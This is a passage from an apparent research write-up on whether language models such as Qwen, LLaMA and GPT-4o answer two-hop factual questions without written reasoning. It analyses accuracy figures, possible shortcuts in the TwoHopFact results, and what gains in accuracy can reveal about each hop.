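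In the full-precision rows for Qwen, accuracy rose from 7B to 14B by 10 percentage points on first facts but by only 1.4 points on second facts. The larger model would probably do better on a first-hop test using all prompts simply because it recalls more of the first facts correctly. This gives some support to the suspicion that LLaMA-2's first-hop results improve with size partly for the same reason.

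The table also contains a sign of shortcuts. A model that answered only by combining facts it knew could get a two-hop question right only if it knew the first fact. Qwen2.5-7B knew the first fact for 25.03% of prompts and answered 20.61% of the two-hop questions correctly. Without shortcuts, it would have had to combine the facts successfully for at least 82% of the prompts where it knew the first fact. For the GPTQ version of Llama3-8B, that figure would have had to be at least 89%.

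Those rates are suspiciously high. Llama 3 8B knew both facts for 1,029 of the two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues used, and it answered 609 of those (59%) correctly. Many correct answers on TwoHopFact probably came from guessing, copying or direct links. Strict grading could explain some of the difference, for example if it marked a correct singer wrong because the model worded the name differently.

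### What higher accuracy can show

The LessWrong post's results for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro show that models have become much better at answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. Size alone doesn't explain such gains. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the compositionality gap on two-hop questions was 56% for GPT-J and 41% for Llama 3 8B, although the two models are similar in size.

We can't tell from accuracy which hop improved, even if we leave shortcuts aside and count only questions where the model knows both facts. An accuracy of 10% could mean that a model recalls the bridge entity on 10% of questions and always uses it correctly, or that it always recalls the entity and uses it correctly 10% of the time. If a later model reaches 60%, recall must have improved in the first case and use in the second.

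A model that answers by taking two steps must complete both hops on every question it gets right. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of country questions correctly, so it completed the second hop on at least that share of them, unless it used direct links that the filters missed. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that a flat second hop in LLaMA-2 reflects a fundamental limit of transformers or their training. Such a limit either could not apply to countries or would have to apply mainly to entities, such as years, that models seldom use as the starting point for another fact.
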